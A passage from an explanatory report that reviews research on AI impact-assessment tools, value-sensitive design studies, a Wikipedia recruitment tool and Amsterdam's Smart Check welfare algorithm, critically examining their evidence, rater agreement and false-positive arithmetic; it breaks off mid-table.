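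One participant in the Farsight experiment described moving from "protecting the AI company" to thinking about users. The developers at IBM could have benefited from a similar shift, since they mostly considered whether their products would work and sell. But the Farsight participants were assessing invented features and had no launch date or clients. They also wrote their last list straight after using the tool, so it is not known whether the effect would last a month.

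### Why it matters that the raters disagreed

Listing more harms is useful only if some of them are worth acting on. Wang and colleagues therefore asked seven people with experience in responsible AI to rate the harms from 1 to 4 for likelihood and severity. Three raters, chosen at random, rated each harm. Four of the seven had co-written the study, but none of the seven knew which aid a participant had used.

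The average ratings did not change significantly with any of the aids. Wang and colleagues conclude that Farsight helps people find more harms of the same quality, but the ratings are too unreliable to show that the quality was the same. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between raters, averaged 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

For example, one participant wrote that a wrong summary could damage a journalist's reputation. The three raters scored this 1, 4 and 3 for likelihood and 1, 3 and 4 for severity. If the paper lists the raters in the same order both times, multiplying each rater's two scores gives 1, 12 and 12 out of 16. A company would ignore this risk or put it near the top of its list depending on which rater it asked.

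The raters agreed on some points despite the low kappas. In a published sample of 14 harms from the email task, all three raters agreed on the likelihood of six, rating each a 3. They seem to have agreed that many of the harms were fairly likely, but they disagreed about which were more likely or worse than others. A team needs that ranking to decide what to fix first.

Averaging three ratings helps only a little. If 0.09 is roughly the reliability of one rater's severity scores, a standard formula (Spearman–Brown) gives a reliability of 0.23 for the average of three:

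(3 × 0.09) / (1 + 2 × 0.09) = 0.23

This means about three quarters of the variation in the averages came from which raters happened to assess each harm, or from other noise. Reaching a reliability of 0.8, a common target, would take about 40 raters per harm. Because the comparison between aids covers many harms, it would probably still have shown a large change in quality, but it could easily have missed a moderate improvement or decline.

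Wang and colleagues think that raters with different backgrounds will always disagree to some extent, because someone who knows how journalists work will judge the risk to them differently from someone who doesn't. They suggest recruiting raters from the groups that a product may harm. That would make the ratings better informed, but not necessarily more consistent. Until raters agree more, a tool that helps people list risks does only part of an assessment, and anyone who ranks the list should show how much the raters differed instead of giving a single score.

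### Teams with and without AI help

Farsight helps one person at a time, but companies often assess risks in groups. In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) studied whether AI could help teams using two established brainstorming methods.

In a *futures wheel*, a team writes a trend in the middle of a board, repeatedly asks what would happen next, and writes the answers in rings around it. If the trend is that companion chatbots become common, the team might write in the first ring that lonely people talk to a chatbot every evening, in the second that they see less of their friends, and in the third that local clubs close for lack of members. An idea goes into the first ring only if everyone finds it plausible.

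In *empathy mapping*, the team instead chooses a stakeholder and writes down what that person sees, says, does, hears, thinks and feels about the product. Each team in these workshops did this twice, once for a stakeholder its members could relate to and once for one they could not.

With both methods, the teams then marked each idea as good, bad or neutral, grouped the ideas and proposed controls for the risks.

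The researchers first held five workshops with 28 people to design the AI tool. Participants found an early version intrusive because it added its own ideas to the board every few minutes, and one called it "patronising". The final version responded only when asked. It could give a hint of a few words, suggest a risk, benefit or control, sort the notes into groups, or look up past incidents.

Ten more workshops, with 54 people in total, tested this version. Six were about a chatbot for companionship and emotional support, and four were about a system for allocating donated kidneys. Half of the teams had the tool. Two of the chatbot teams, one with the tool and one without, used a blank board instead of a structured method.

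| | Without AI | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot: benefits | 29 | 68 | 134% |
| Chatbot: risks | 80 | 96 | 20% |
| Chatbot: controls | 54 | 78 | 44% |
| Kidneys: benefits | 27 | 33 | 22% |
| Kidneys: risks | 42 | 46 | 10% |
| Kidneys: controls | 29 | 59 | 103% |

Govers and colleagues report that AI help increased the number of impacts, their term for all three kinds of idea combined, by 48% for the chatbot and 22% for the kidney system. The chatbot figure matches the totals in the table, but the kidney total rose from 98 to 138, an increase of 41%. The 22% figure is the increase in benefits alone.

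Neither headline figure is a good measure of how much the tool helped teams find risks, because the number of risks found rose by only 20% and 10%. The kidney teams with AI help had 14 members in total, compared with 11 in the teams without it, so even their 10% increase may be due to the extra people. The tool seems to have been more useful for thinking of benefits and controls.

The researchers recruited raters online who used AI regularly and worked in law or AI engineering, and five of them rated each idea. For the chatbot, the ideas from teams with AI help scored higher on six of eight measures. The risks averaged 3.86 out of 5 for plausibility with AI and 3.56 without it, and 3.56 for severity with AI and 3.30 without it. The risks were no more original. For the kidney system, the ideas were clearly better in only two ways. The risks were more specific to the product, and the controls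 seemed more likely to work.

These raters agreed far more closely than those in the Farsight experiment, which makes their ratings more credible. Their Kendall's W, which measures how similarly raters order things, was 0.71, where 1 means identical orders. W is not directly comparable with kappa.

The small number of groups is a more serious problem. The hundreds of rated ideas came from only ten groups, with one workshop for each combination of product, method and AI help, so a single talkative or well-informed group could account for a result. The members of each group had also signed up as individuals, whereas a real product team has a manager in the room and past disagreements.

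The choice of method may matter as much as the AI. For the chatbot, risks from empathy mapping had the highest average plausibility (4.03). The average for the futures wheel fell from 3.69 in the first ring to 3.32 in the third, compared with 3.72 for a blank board. This decline makes sense because each ring is a guess based on the previous one. For the kidney system, however, raters considered the risks from the futures wheel more severe than those from empathy mapping.

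### How the AI's suggestions differed from people's

Govers and colleagues noticed that the risks people suggested were more often about society as a whole and about effects that take years to appear, while the AI's suggestions were mostly about what a model might do wrong and about legal problems. This is their impression from reading the ideas, and they published no counts.

The tool's instructions may partly explain the difference. They required the model to write a specific, actionable risk in fewer than ten words, and gave the example of software that misjudges CVs from people with non-English names. A model with such instructions will tend to describe faults in software. The slow decline of local clubs would be hard to express in that format. People using the futures wheel had instructions to think several steps ahead. A different prompt might have made the risks the AI suggested more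 like theirs.

The teams mostly preferred to think for themselves at first and turned to the tool when they ran out of ideas or time. Fewer than a quarter of the ideas came directly from it. Several participants were uneasy about letting the AI contribute ideas, and one worried that "it is teaching people to use the right answer". The feature that sorted notes into groups was especially popular. Participants also valued the past incidents, such as cases of romance fraud involving chatbots, because they made risks concrete.

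Participants who had AI help with the chatbot felt less anxious about being responsible for it and more confident about assessing its risks. They were also more willing to use the chatbot themselves or recommend it to a friend or relative (2.74 out of 5, compared with 1.97). Govers and colleagues treat these results as an improvement. But these teams had listed more risks, and more severe ones, than the other teams, and nobody had built any of the controls they proposed. A risk assessment may do harm if it makes people more comfortable with a product before anyone has made it safer.

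Farsight made some of its users feel anxious or overwhelmed because it listed harms without suggesting what to do about them. One user said that people have an "empathy quota" and that a warning without a remedy might use it up. Proposing controls probably makes people feel better, but a company should judge a tool by whether the controls get built.

### AI LEGO and RiskLens

The people who understand a design technically are often not the ones who review it for harm. AI LEGO addresses this problem, which neither Farsight nor the workshops dealt with. An AI developer describes the plan in linked blocks, one for each stage, such as choosing the data, training the model and testing it. A product manager or designer then reviews each block, guided by a question, for example whether the measures of success are sufficient. The reviewer can also create imaginary stakeholders and have a language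 model write how each might react to the plan.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested AI LEGO with 18 practitioners in six teams of one AI developer, one product manager and one designer. The developers drafted plans, and the other two reviewed them separately. The reviewers found an average of 1.9 problems per plan with Google Docs and a standard table for listing harms, 3.7 with a version of AI LEGO that had no imaginary stakeholders, and 5.6 with the full version.

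Part of the first increase may have come from clearer plans, because the reviewers using Google Docs read plans that developers had also written in Google Docs, and several struggled with the jargon. The imaginary stakeholders were the only difference between the two versions of AI LEGO, so the increase from 3.7 to 5.6 is better evidence that the stakeholders help. One product manager found them useful for thinking of unusual cases.

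Two of the authors rated the harms without knowing which tool a reviewer had used. They considered the harms reviewers found with AI LEGO more likely than those found with Google Docs, but not more severe. The two experts' initial kappas were 0.64 for likelihood and 0.51 for severity, much higher than in the Farsight experiment. They then settled their differences and wrote a marking guide. However, two colleagues on the same project may agree because they think alike, even if their ratings are wrong.

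Wu and colleagues based the products on real cases from the AI Incident Database, so they could have counted how many reviewers foresaw what actually went wrong. Instead, they counted and rated the harms the reviewers listed. The study also ended once the reviewers had made their lists, so no developer had to revise a plan.

RiskLens concentrates on finding past incidents that are relevant to a new product. Farsight looks for reports with similar text, so it can miss a useful case from another field. RiskLens also compares products and incidents on eight features, such as the type of technology, the users and the scale of use. It scores each incident by adding up the matches, with some features weighted more than others, and combining the total with the similarity of the text. The user sees the five highest-scoring incidents, with a description of how something similar could happen with the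 new product, ratings of the risk and suggested controls.

For a digital wallet that stores receipts, for example, RiskLens recommended a case in which users of the chatbot company Character AI could see other people's private conversations. A search for similar text returned a dispute about the images Adobe used to train its software. The leak is the more useful warning for a company that will store people's financial records.

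Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, had GPT-4o compare 246 pairs of recommendations like these, and it preferred the one from RiskLens in 86.2% of them. But RiskLens had learned from relevance scores that GPT-4o also produced, so the result partly shows that RiskLens had learned to match GPT-4o's preferences. One author judged 50 of the pairs and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them, which gives the result some support, though the author was not independent either.

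The researchers also asked 21 people, mostly graduate students and researchers, to plan a risk assessment for a product, then revise the plan after using RiskLens. They rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures. They agreed quite strongly that they considered a broader range of risks (4.24 out of 5), and less strongly that they had become better at setting priorities (3.52). One participant said that the incidents had replaced a "gut feeling" with reasons they could defend.

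The study had no comparison group, and people who have just spent an hour or more on a plan may well prefer the second draft whatever software they used. Tang and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that a single session cannot show whether people would keep using the tool.

### Are longer lists worth having?

The best argument for these tools is that they take little effort and reach people who would otherwise do nothing. FMEA and STPA took an expert 10 to 12 hours for each stage of the image tool, whereas participants in the Farsight experiment spent at most 25 minutes with the software. A team also can't rate or fix a risk that nobody has mentioned. If the software reminds the essay team that a pupil might describe abuse at home, that one suggestion could make up for 30 useless ones.

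But the useless suggestions can make a team less likely to deal with a serious risk. Suppose the essay team has 15 risks on its list, one of them very serious, and time to deal with five. If the team is so bad at judging severity that it in effect picks at random, it has a one in three chance of dealing with the serious risk. If software adds 15 trivial risks, the chance falls to one in six. But if the serious risk was missing from the list and the software adds it along with 14 trivial ones, the chance rises from zero to one in six.

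So the software helps a team that has overlooked something serious but can hinder one that hasn't, and a team can't know in advance which it is. It can limit the damage by writing its own list first, as most workshop participants preferred to do, and then searching the software's suggestions only for severe harms it missed. Real teams choose better than at random, but the Farsight ratings suggest that they shouldn't be too confident in their choices.

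Teams may also defer to the software, though the evidence on this is mixed. Users of Farsight argued with its suggestions and deleted some. They disagreed, for instance, about whether a maths tutor does harm if students without it feel left behind. The workshop teams wrote most of their ideas themselves. But one participant said that under time pressure the group became "less critical of what the tool said", and most product teams work under more pressure than volunteers in a workshop.

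Deferring to the software would matter most where it overlooks the same problems as the team. Wu and colleagues warn that their imaginary stakeholders may repeat common assumptions and are unlikely to reveal problems that people know from their own lives or culture. An Indian lender could ask a model to play ten loan applicants and still hear nothing about caste. The lender might then feel that it had consulted its customers without speaking to any. One designer who used AI LEGO said they could not know which harms were true or important without further research.

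It is also unclear whether the tools work for developers who aren't interested. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), a study of how to engage such developers in responsible AI work, gives reason to suspect that the tools work better for people who are already motivated. The participants in all these experiments had volunteered, and the researchers had set aside time for them to think about harm. At work, a developer can ignore Farsight's symbol, and may learn to do so if it appears too often.

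Warnings might be easier to act on if they came with advice on reducing the risks. *Privy* (2025) describes a tool that helps developers identify and reduce privacy risks. The paper compares a version that uses a language model against a fixed template, in a study of 24 AI practitioners who were not privacy experts. The participants tried the tool on product ideas, however, so this study too concerns plans.

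The Farsight experiment comes closest to showing a change in a design. Several participants thought of safeguards without being asked, such as letting people appeal when a toxicity detector removed their posts. One said they would reconsider whether the feature was worth developing. But the features were exercises, so participants had no real product to change or cancel.

A company could fairly easily test whether these warnings change what developers build. Because Farsight runs inside the program where developers write prompts, Google could give it to a random half of its teams, then compare the two groups' later prompts and any features they limited, delayed or dropped. It would take longer to find out whether users came to less harm.

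## Value-sensitive design tested against ordinary product planning

Tools such as Farsight help developers ask what might go wrong with a product, while *value-sensitive design* begins with what the people affected by the product care about. Designers turn those values into requirements for the system and treat anything that threatens the values as a risk. Batya Friedman and colleagues at the University of Washington developed the method in the 1990s.

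In an experiment in Vienna, students named no possible harms in an ordinary product plan, then about ten per product when they used a version of value-sensitive design. Much of that difference probably came from the wording of the two tasks. A project on Wikipedia offers better evidence that the method can change a design, because its researchers built a working tool and revised it in response to editors' feedback.

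### The three investigations

Suppose a company is planning a teddy bear that talks with children aged two to nine through a microphone and speech software.

In the *conceptual* investigation, the team works out whom the bear affects and what they value. The child and parents are the obvious stakeholders, but the bear will also record a friend who comes to play. Friedman and colleagues list 13 values as a starting point, including privacy, autonomy, freedom from bias and calmness.

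In the *empirical* investigation, the team finds out what these people say and do, for example by interviewing parents and watching children play with a prototype. What people say can differ from what they do, as when parents say privacy matters to them but never open the privacy settings.

In the *technical* investigation, the team examines how each feature helps or hinders those values. An always-on microphone makes the bear more responsive but less private. If the bear listens only while the child squeezes its paw, it records much less but is less of a companion.

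The team can start with any of the three and should repeat them as the design changes.

"Privacy" is too general a word to build from. *Reflections on Putting AI Ethics into Practice* describes how designers translate a value into concrete standards, or norms, and then into design requirements. For the bear, this might give:

| Stage | Example |
|---|---|
| Value | Privacy |
| Norm | Nobody outside the family hears what a child says to the bear |
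| Requirement | The bear processes speech inside the toy and sends no recordings or transcripts over the internet |
| Test | A tester talks to the bear under every setting and inspects all the data it sends; the bear fails if any speech leaves it |

Another team could start with the same value and choose a different norm, such as letting parents decide what the company keeps. It might then require a button that deletes recordings from the company's servers within a day. Both bears could pass their tests, but only the first would protect the child if someone broke into the servers.

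*Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence* (Cociancig and Heuer, 2026) reviewed 37 studies that applied the method to AI. Most of the technical investigations involved a translation of this kind, but few followed a set procedure for it. The researchers in one study conceded that "usually more than one translation is possible".

### Value-based engineering and its standard

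*Value-based engineering* is a more prescriptive relative of the method. Sarah Spiekermann of the Vienna University of Economics and Business helped to develop it, and it informed ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000, an international standard that sets out a process for addressing ethical concerns during system design. Designers answer three questions, each from a different tradition in moral philosophy:

| Tradition | Question | One answer for a food-delivery app |
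|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences for everyone | What benefits and harms would follow if many people used the product? | Couriers have less contact with other people |
| Virtue ethics, which is concerned with good character | How would using the product for a long time change people's character? | Couriers become more punctual |
| Deontology, which is concerned with duties | Which principles that you would want everyone to follow does the product support or undermine? | Respect for privacy |

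The question about character is the most unusual of the three. For the bear, it might lead a team to ask whether a child who always has a digital companion becomes less brave without it.

### The experiment with 71 students

Bednar and Spiekermann (2023), in *The Power of Ethics*, compared the three questions with *product roadmapping*, a common way of planning which features a product should gain over time. The 71 participants were master's students of information systems, with training in both computing and business. Each worked on one of three products:

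- an app that organises the work of couriers who deliver restaurant food by bicycle, modelled on the company Foodora (12 students)
- a smart teddy bear (24 students)
- a telemedicine system, in which a general practitioner makes a first diagnosis online and refers the patient to a specialist whom other doctors recommend (35 students in 18 teams)

These products were only partly AI. The courier app mainly handled jobs, contracts and payments. The telemedicine system, which belonged to a real start-up, included software that recommended doctors. The bear was an invented product that students could add AI functions to.

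All the students began with about six hours of lectures on planning new products and then drew up a roadmap. They later had six hours of teaching on the three ethical theories and answered the three questions about the same product. For each benefit, harm, virtue or principle, they named the value involved and proposed a feature to protect or promote it.

The students produced more than 2,000 ideas. Two coders gave each idea a label and noted whether it described something good, bad or neutral. If a student wrote that the bear might share a child's data, for example, the coders recorded a negative idea about privacy. An idea counted as a *value idea* if it named a value or virtue or implied one, as encryption implies security. The coders agreed fairly well on the full set of ideas, with kappas of 0.69 for the bear and 0.65 for the app, and they settled the remaining differences by discussion.

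If a student had the same idea in both tasks, Bednar and Spiekermann counted it only for the roadmap. These are the averages per student or, for the telemedicine system, per team:

| | Roadmap | Three ethical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Possible harms | 0 | 10.02 |
| Value ideas | 5.39 | 17.78 |
| Groups of stakeholders | 2.33 | 4.94 |
| Types of value, such as technical or social | 2.09 | 4.30 |

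The ethical questions added more than three times as many value ideas as the roadmaps had produced. In the roadmaps, 62% of the value ideas were technical, such as ease of use and IT security, compared with 5% in the answers to the ethical questions. About half of those answers concerned individuals, for example their health, free time or independence.

### The harms they found and the features they proposed

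For the courier app, students thought that couriers might become exhausted, feel powerless and pay less attention to their surroundings. The bear might hold back a child's creativity, share private data or give parents an excuse to spend less time with the child. A doctor using the telemedicine system might misdiagnose a patient because information was missing. *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy*, a companion paper on the same students, also lists many smaller harms, including bicycle lanes crowded with couriers and the humiliation of having to wear a pink uniform.

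The companion paper lists features such as parental controls, an emergency alarm button, and audio guides or a zoom function for people with poor eyesight. But the list combines ideas from both tasks, and neither paper reports how many harms had a matching remedy. So it is unclear whether the students who worried about exhausted couriers proposed anything that would let couriers rest.

The students almost entirely overlooked the environment. About 1% of the value ideas from the ethical questions concerned it, and nobody mentioned it for the telemedicine system. Bednar and Spiekermann point out that the students could have considered the electronic waste from smart toys or the emissions from running AI.

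Foodora drew public criticism for its low hourly wages and tough policies, so the students' foresight could be checked against real events. Three of the 12 students working on the courier app mentioned fairness when they considered its consequences. Comparing the students' lists with couriers' actual complaints would have been a better test than counting ideas, but Bednar and Spiekermann did not do this.

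### How much of the gain came from the ethical theories

The roadmap instructions told students to list the product's main characteristics, the technology these needed and anything that competitors suggested adding. They did not mention harm, whereas the first ethical question asked for harms directly. So the gap between zero and ten mainly shows that people list harms when asked to.

Bednar and Spiekermann cite a survey in which 89% of product managers said they maintained a roadmap, a larger share than for any other activity. If managers plan as these students did, a company could improve its planning by including one line about harm in its template.

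The students also had three ethical questions to answer and only one roadmap to complete. The question about consequences produced an average of 9.33 new value ideas, the one about character 5.94 and the one about duties 2.50. The consequences question alone produced less than twice as many ideas as the roadmap. The students all did the roadmap first, so they knew the product better when they reached the ethical questions. But the rule about repeated ideas favored the roadmap, because it credited all of them to the roadmap.

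Listing the affected stakeholders first may help teams include more values in a roadmap. According to the companion paper, the telemedicine teams had to do this before they started. Their roadmaps contained 7.72 value ideas on average, compared with about four for each of the other products. The ethical questions then added 2.4 times as many ideas as the roadmap, compared with 3.7 times for the bear and five times for the courier app. The telemedicine roadmaps still contained no harms, and the stakeholder list may not explain the difference in value ideas, because these students also had a different product and mostly worked in pairs.

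The theories probably added something that just asking for harms would not have. Students named 47 different virtues and vices across the three products, and 44 of them came up in answer to the question about character. To measure how much the theories contribute overall, researchers would need a comparison group that lists benefits and harms without six hours of moral philosophy.

As with the software in the previous section, a longer list is not necessarily better. Bednar and Spiekermann treated every value idea as potentially useful, and nobody rated how likely or severe the harms were. The participants were students, and nobody built or changed a product because of their answers. Spiekermann was also testing an approach she had helped create.

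### A recommendation tool for Wikipedia

In *Value-Sensitive Algorithm Design*, Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2018) used an adapted form of the method to build software that would find promising new members for WikiProjects, groups of volunteers who improve Wikipedia's articles on a topic such as medicine or military history. There had been about 2,157 of these groups at the peak, but only 506 were active in July 2017.

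Wikipedia's editors had reason to be wary because earlier software that automatically reversed bad edits had driven away many well-meaning beginners. So before designing anything, the researchers posted questions on the discussion pages of 23 active projects, and 59 members of 17 projects replied.

Organisers wanted to choose whom to invite, and one objected to a system that would "coldly spam invites by algorithm". The researchers made the software recommend people and left organisers to send the invitations, though the software could have done so itself.

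The replies also showed that organisers tended to prefer people with some editing experience, which conflicted with Wikipedia's broader need to keep its beginners. The researchers therefore ranked people with 5 to 99 edits separately from those with 100 to 999, so that the more experienced group would not push the beginners off the list.

The researchers made further changes after the first batch of recommendations. Organisers noticed that some of the recommended editors had a history of vandalism, so the researchers filtered out anyone whom Wikipedia had blocked, banned or warned. They also rewrote the explanations that came with each name, because organisers had not found them helpful. After the second batch, they raised the thresholds for recommending an editor. One algorithm, for instance, now required at least five recent edits on a project's topic instead of one.

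Over six months, 16 organisers used the tool, received 385 recommendations and sent 100 invitations. They invited 32% of the recommended beginners and 34% of the more experienced newcomers, so the separate rankings seem to have worked. The more experienced newcomers who received an invitation became significantly more active in the project than a comparison group. Organisers chose whom to invite, so part of this difference may reflect good choices rather than the invitations themselves. The paper's summary of its main findings mentions no such gain for beginners.

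In terms of the five steps, people noticed a risk, and the researchers took it seriously and had the authority to change the design because they were building it themselves. The evidence on reduced harm is incomplete. Nobody tested a fully automatic version, so it is impossible to say how many people it would have annoyed or driven away.

The conditions were also unusually favourable. The project took nine months, and the researchers had no product to sell. The software was simple too, and the algorithm that organisers rated highest only counted a person's recent edits on the topic. A company building on a large language model would find it harder to turn an objection into a change in the system's behaviour.

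### No theory to rank the values

Critics such as Noëmi Manders-Huits object that value-sensitive design lacks an ethical theory and so cannot separate what matters morally from what people happen to want. Interviews might show that most parents want to listen to their child's conversations with the bear, but not whether the company should let them.

Friedman and her co-author David Hendry reply that moral philosophy is full of disagreement, and that leaving the choice of ethical theory open lets designers adapt the method. For example, Aimee van Wynsberghe based her healthcare robot work on care ethics, which emphasises relationships and people's needs.

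Bednar and Spiekermann propose using several ethical theories together. This makes the list of values longer but does not rank them, because the theories can conflict. If constant monitoring by the bear prevented a few accidents but took away every child's privacy, a utilitarian might accept it and a deontologist might reject it.

The companion paper warns that people can also mistake business habits for moral duties. Four of the 18 telemedicine teams named efficiency when they considered which principles everyone should follow.

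Cociancig and Heuer found that only two of the 37 studies took their values from an explicit ethical theory. They think that, in practice, adopting a theory only replaces the method's list of values with another list, ranked by priority. They would let each team choose whether to use a theory but have it state any moral commitments it makes. That seems reasonable, especially since people in different cultures may rank values differently. Stating these commitments lets outsiders criticise a team's ranking, but the ranking could still be wrong.

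Starting from a list also has drawbacks. One of Friedman's 13 values is universal usability, meaning that everyone can use the system, but none of the 37 studies addressed it. In Vienna, a third of the telemedicine teams, working without a list, thought of accessibility when they considered the system's consequences.

### Vague guidance for AI teams

Value-sensitive design is harder to apply to AI because a system that learns from its users can change after the team has tested it. Umbrello and van de Poel (2021) argue in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles* that AI, and machine learning in particular, requires a somewhat modified approach.

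Cociancig and Heuer found little sign that designers had adapted value-sensitive design to AI. Studies of chatbots, drones and other systems followed much the same procedure. Of the 37 studies, 21 carried out all three of the method's investigations, but only one reported repeating any of them, although repetition is central to the method. However, the review excluded studies that had modified the method, so it probably understates how far designers have adapted it to AI. Zhu and colleagues, for instance, revised their tool twice in response to organisers' comments.

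The clearer process that Cociancig and Heuer propose has roughly these steps:

1. The researchers write down their own values concerning the technology.
2. They identify the stakeholders and the values at stake, using an established technique.
3. They gather evidence from stakeholders, or from public debate if interviews would cost too much.
4. They turn the values into a mock-up or prototype, and check it with stakeholders or against a similar existing system.
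5. They repeat the investigations and revise the design.

For a psychotherapy chatbot, Cociancig and Heuer would interview users, ask a group of psychotherapists about topics such as data storage and the chatbot's emotional responses, and compare a prototype with an existing chatbot. The first step is a useful addition, because researchers often decide which values to study without disclosing their own. But they only sketched this project and a similar one for a self-driving car, so the process still needs a trial.

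Teams might prefer guidance in the form of a toolkit, such as a set of cards with questions. In *Guidelines for Integrating Value Sensitive Design in Responsible AI Toolkits*, Sadek, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) narrowed 63 toolkits to 21 that were for technical staff and did not focus on regulation. They found signs of recent use for only six of the 21, which suggests that getting developers to use a toolkit is much harder than publishing one.

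Sadek and colleagues tried two of the six toolkits, one from Nokia and one from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in four online workshops with 17 early-career AI researchers, most of them master's students. Participants matched the values of value-sensitive design to the Nokia cards, first on their own and then as a group, before brainstorming with each toolkit. Sadek and colleagues report that the method's values aligned closely with those of responsible AI, that examples helped participants learn, and that open-ended questions encouraged them to work together.

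The finding about alignment is weak evidence because the groups were told to discuss each card until they agreed. Two of the four authors also worked for Nokia's research laboratory. The paper's advice to include examples and make toolkits easier to act on is sensible, but the workshops could not show whether a toolkit leads anyone to build a different system.

### When values conflict

The courier app shows how values can conflict. Seven of the 12 students named privacy as a principle the app might affect, but the features in the companion paper include tracking couriers to check their reliability and performance. A company can track couriers less closely, but it cannot give restaurants a complete record of each delivery without observing couriers.

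Friedman and Hendry suggest two strategies for such cases. Designers can look for an action that everyone supports despite their different values, or they can pause until people reach a consensus, though a company with a launch date is unlikely to pause for long.

Zhu and colleagues had more definite rules. They dropped any option that some stakeholders strongly opposed, favoured options that some liked and nobody strongly opposed, and built several versions where preferences varied. This worked on Wikipedia because a compromise required little sacrifice. Organisers kept control of invitations, and newcomers still received them.

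But the first rule gives a veto to the people the designers consult. Zhu and colleagues surveyed organisers and relied on earlier research for the views of newcomers. In one case the organisers' view also prevailed over research findings. Past data suggested that people with personal connections to a project's members do well there, but some organisers doubted this. The algorithm that looked for such connections confused some organisers and received the lowest ratings, and the researchers withdrew it after the first batch.

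Values can conflict even when all stakeholders share them. *Keeping Community in the Loop* (2020), a study of ORES, Wikipedia's system for predicting quality, reports no obvious conflicts between stakeholder groups but various tensions between their shared values. Two of these values were reducing the work of maintaining Wikipedia and keeping human judgement as the final authority. These conflict because every decision that a person checks takes some of the time that the software was supposed to save.

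Park, Karahalios and colleagues (2022), in *Power Dynamics and Value Conflicts in Designing and Maintaining Socio-Technical Algorithmic Processes*, note that researchers still know little about conflicts between stakeholders when designers define a system's values. Cociancig and Heuer point to participatory value evaluation, a technique from policy research that one study used to rank people's preferences. The ranking sets priorities, but a large group of customers could still outvote a small group of couriers.

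Sometimes a better design removes most of a conflict between people's interests. If parents want a talking toy bear to keep their child safe, the bear could process sound on the device, recognise a smoke alarm and send a warning without transmitting any speech. Someone at the company would still have to decide whether parents may listen to what an eight-year-old tells the bear in confidence, and should record the reason and whose interests were given less weight.

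A delivery company could go further and let couriers help decide how closely the app tracks them. The couriers might well reject a feature the company has already promised to restaurants.

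## Amsterdam's welfare algorithm and the people it would judge

*Participatory design* would give the couriers that kind of say, because it lets the people a system will affect take part in decisions about it. It began in Scandinavia in the 1960s, when designers involved workers in planning their own jobs and workplaces. Interviews and workshops can show designers what people value, but participatory design is also meant to give those people some control over the result.

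From 2019, the city of Amsterdam developed Smart Check, software to select welfare applications for its staff to investigate. The city consulted a council of benefit recipients and advocates, which advised it in March 2022 to drop the project. The developers removed some of the software's inputs because of the council's criticism, but the city continued the project for another 20 months and stopped only after trying the software on real applicants.

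### What the city hoped to achieve

In Amsterdam, a caseworker checks each welfare application and passes suspicious ones to investigators. Investigators can demand bank records, summon the applicant to city hall and sometimes visit the person's home unannounced. Payments may be late in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to Harry Bodaar, a welfare adviser to the city interviewed for Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In such cases, he said, the city may have "wrongly harassed people".

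Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's first check. The city hoped that it would flag fewer people and that a larger share of those flagged would have real errors in their applications. One internal document projected that the software would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection, since people who receive benefits by mistake have to pay them back.

The city had good reason to be careful. The Dutch national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Trouw, a Dutch newspaper that took part in the investigation of Smart Check, reports that Amsterdam was determined to avoid the secrecy and bias of earlier systems.

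### How Smart Check scored an application

The software calculated a risk score from 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. It flagged applications that scored above 0.56. The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how each input affected the score. The inputs did not include gender, nationality or age, and the developers tried to avoid indirect clues to ethnicity, such as postcodes.

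The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Sennay Ghebreab, who directs an AI laboratory at the University of Amsterdam that the city consulted, warned that such data can pass on old prejudices. If caseworkers had made more mistakes about one ethnic group, the model could wrongly predict that members of that group were more likely to commit fraud.

The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, which obtained the model's code and test results from the city, found another problem with the training data. In *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, it reports that more than half of the past cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. Problems were therefore far more common in the cases the model learned from than in the applications it had to assess. The city also admitted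 that the labels were open to subjective interpretation.

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, and the developers completed several impact assessments, including one on human rights. The software would only advise. According to *Researchworthiness*, in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, one employee would check whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second would investigate it, and a third would decide on the benefit.

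### The Participation Council's objections

The Participation Council, a group of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, advised the city on work and welfare. City staff first presented Smart Check to the council in the autumn of 2021 and returned for two more meetings.

The meetings did not convince the council. In its March 2022 letter, it wrote that "such an experiment affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research website, the council thought that treating characteristics such as age as signs of fraud was discriminatory, and that processing so much personal data to find a few irregularities was disproportionate. It also objected to the city using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control.

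Because of the council's criticism, the developers reduced the number of inputs and removed those that seemed most likely to discriminate, such as age. But the city continued with the project.

Anke van der Vliet, a member who had campaigned for women on welfare since the 1970s, told the journalists that the council had distrusted the project from the start. She said members wanted to know, "is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" Henk Kroon of the Amsterdam Welfare Association, which helps people who receive benefits, worried that officials could "hide themselves behind digital walls" when the software made a mistake.

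Paul de Koning, a consultant who managed the later pilot, doubted that the whole council would ever have supported Smart Check. He thought there was "too much emotion in that group" about the benefits system, and that its members were afraid of another scandal. He may be right that no version of the software would have satisfied them. But their fear was reasonable so soon after the last scandal, and anyone can check the council's point about proportionality with some arithmetic.

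### How many honest people would be flagged?

The council's letter put the share of fraudulent applications at around 3%. In 1,000 applications, that makes 30 fraudulent ones and 970 honest ones. Suppose the software flags 70% of the fraudulent applications, which is 21. How many honest people it flags depends on how often it is wrong about them:

| Share of honest applicants flagged | Honest people flagged per 1,000 applications | Honest people as a share of everyone flagged |
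|---|---|---|
| 2% | 19 | 48% |
| 5% | 49 | 70% |
| 10% | 97 | 82% |

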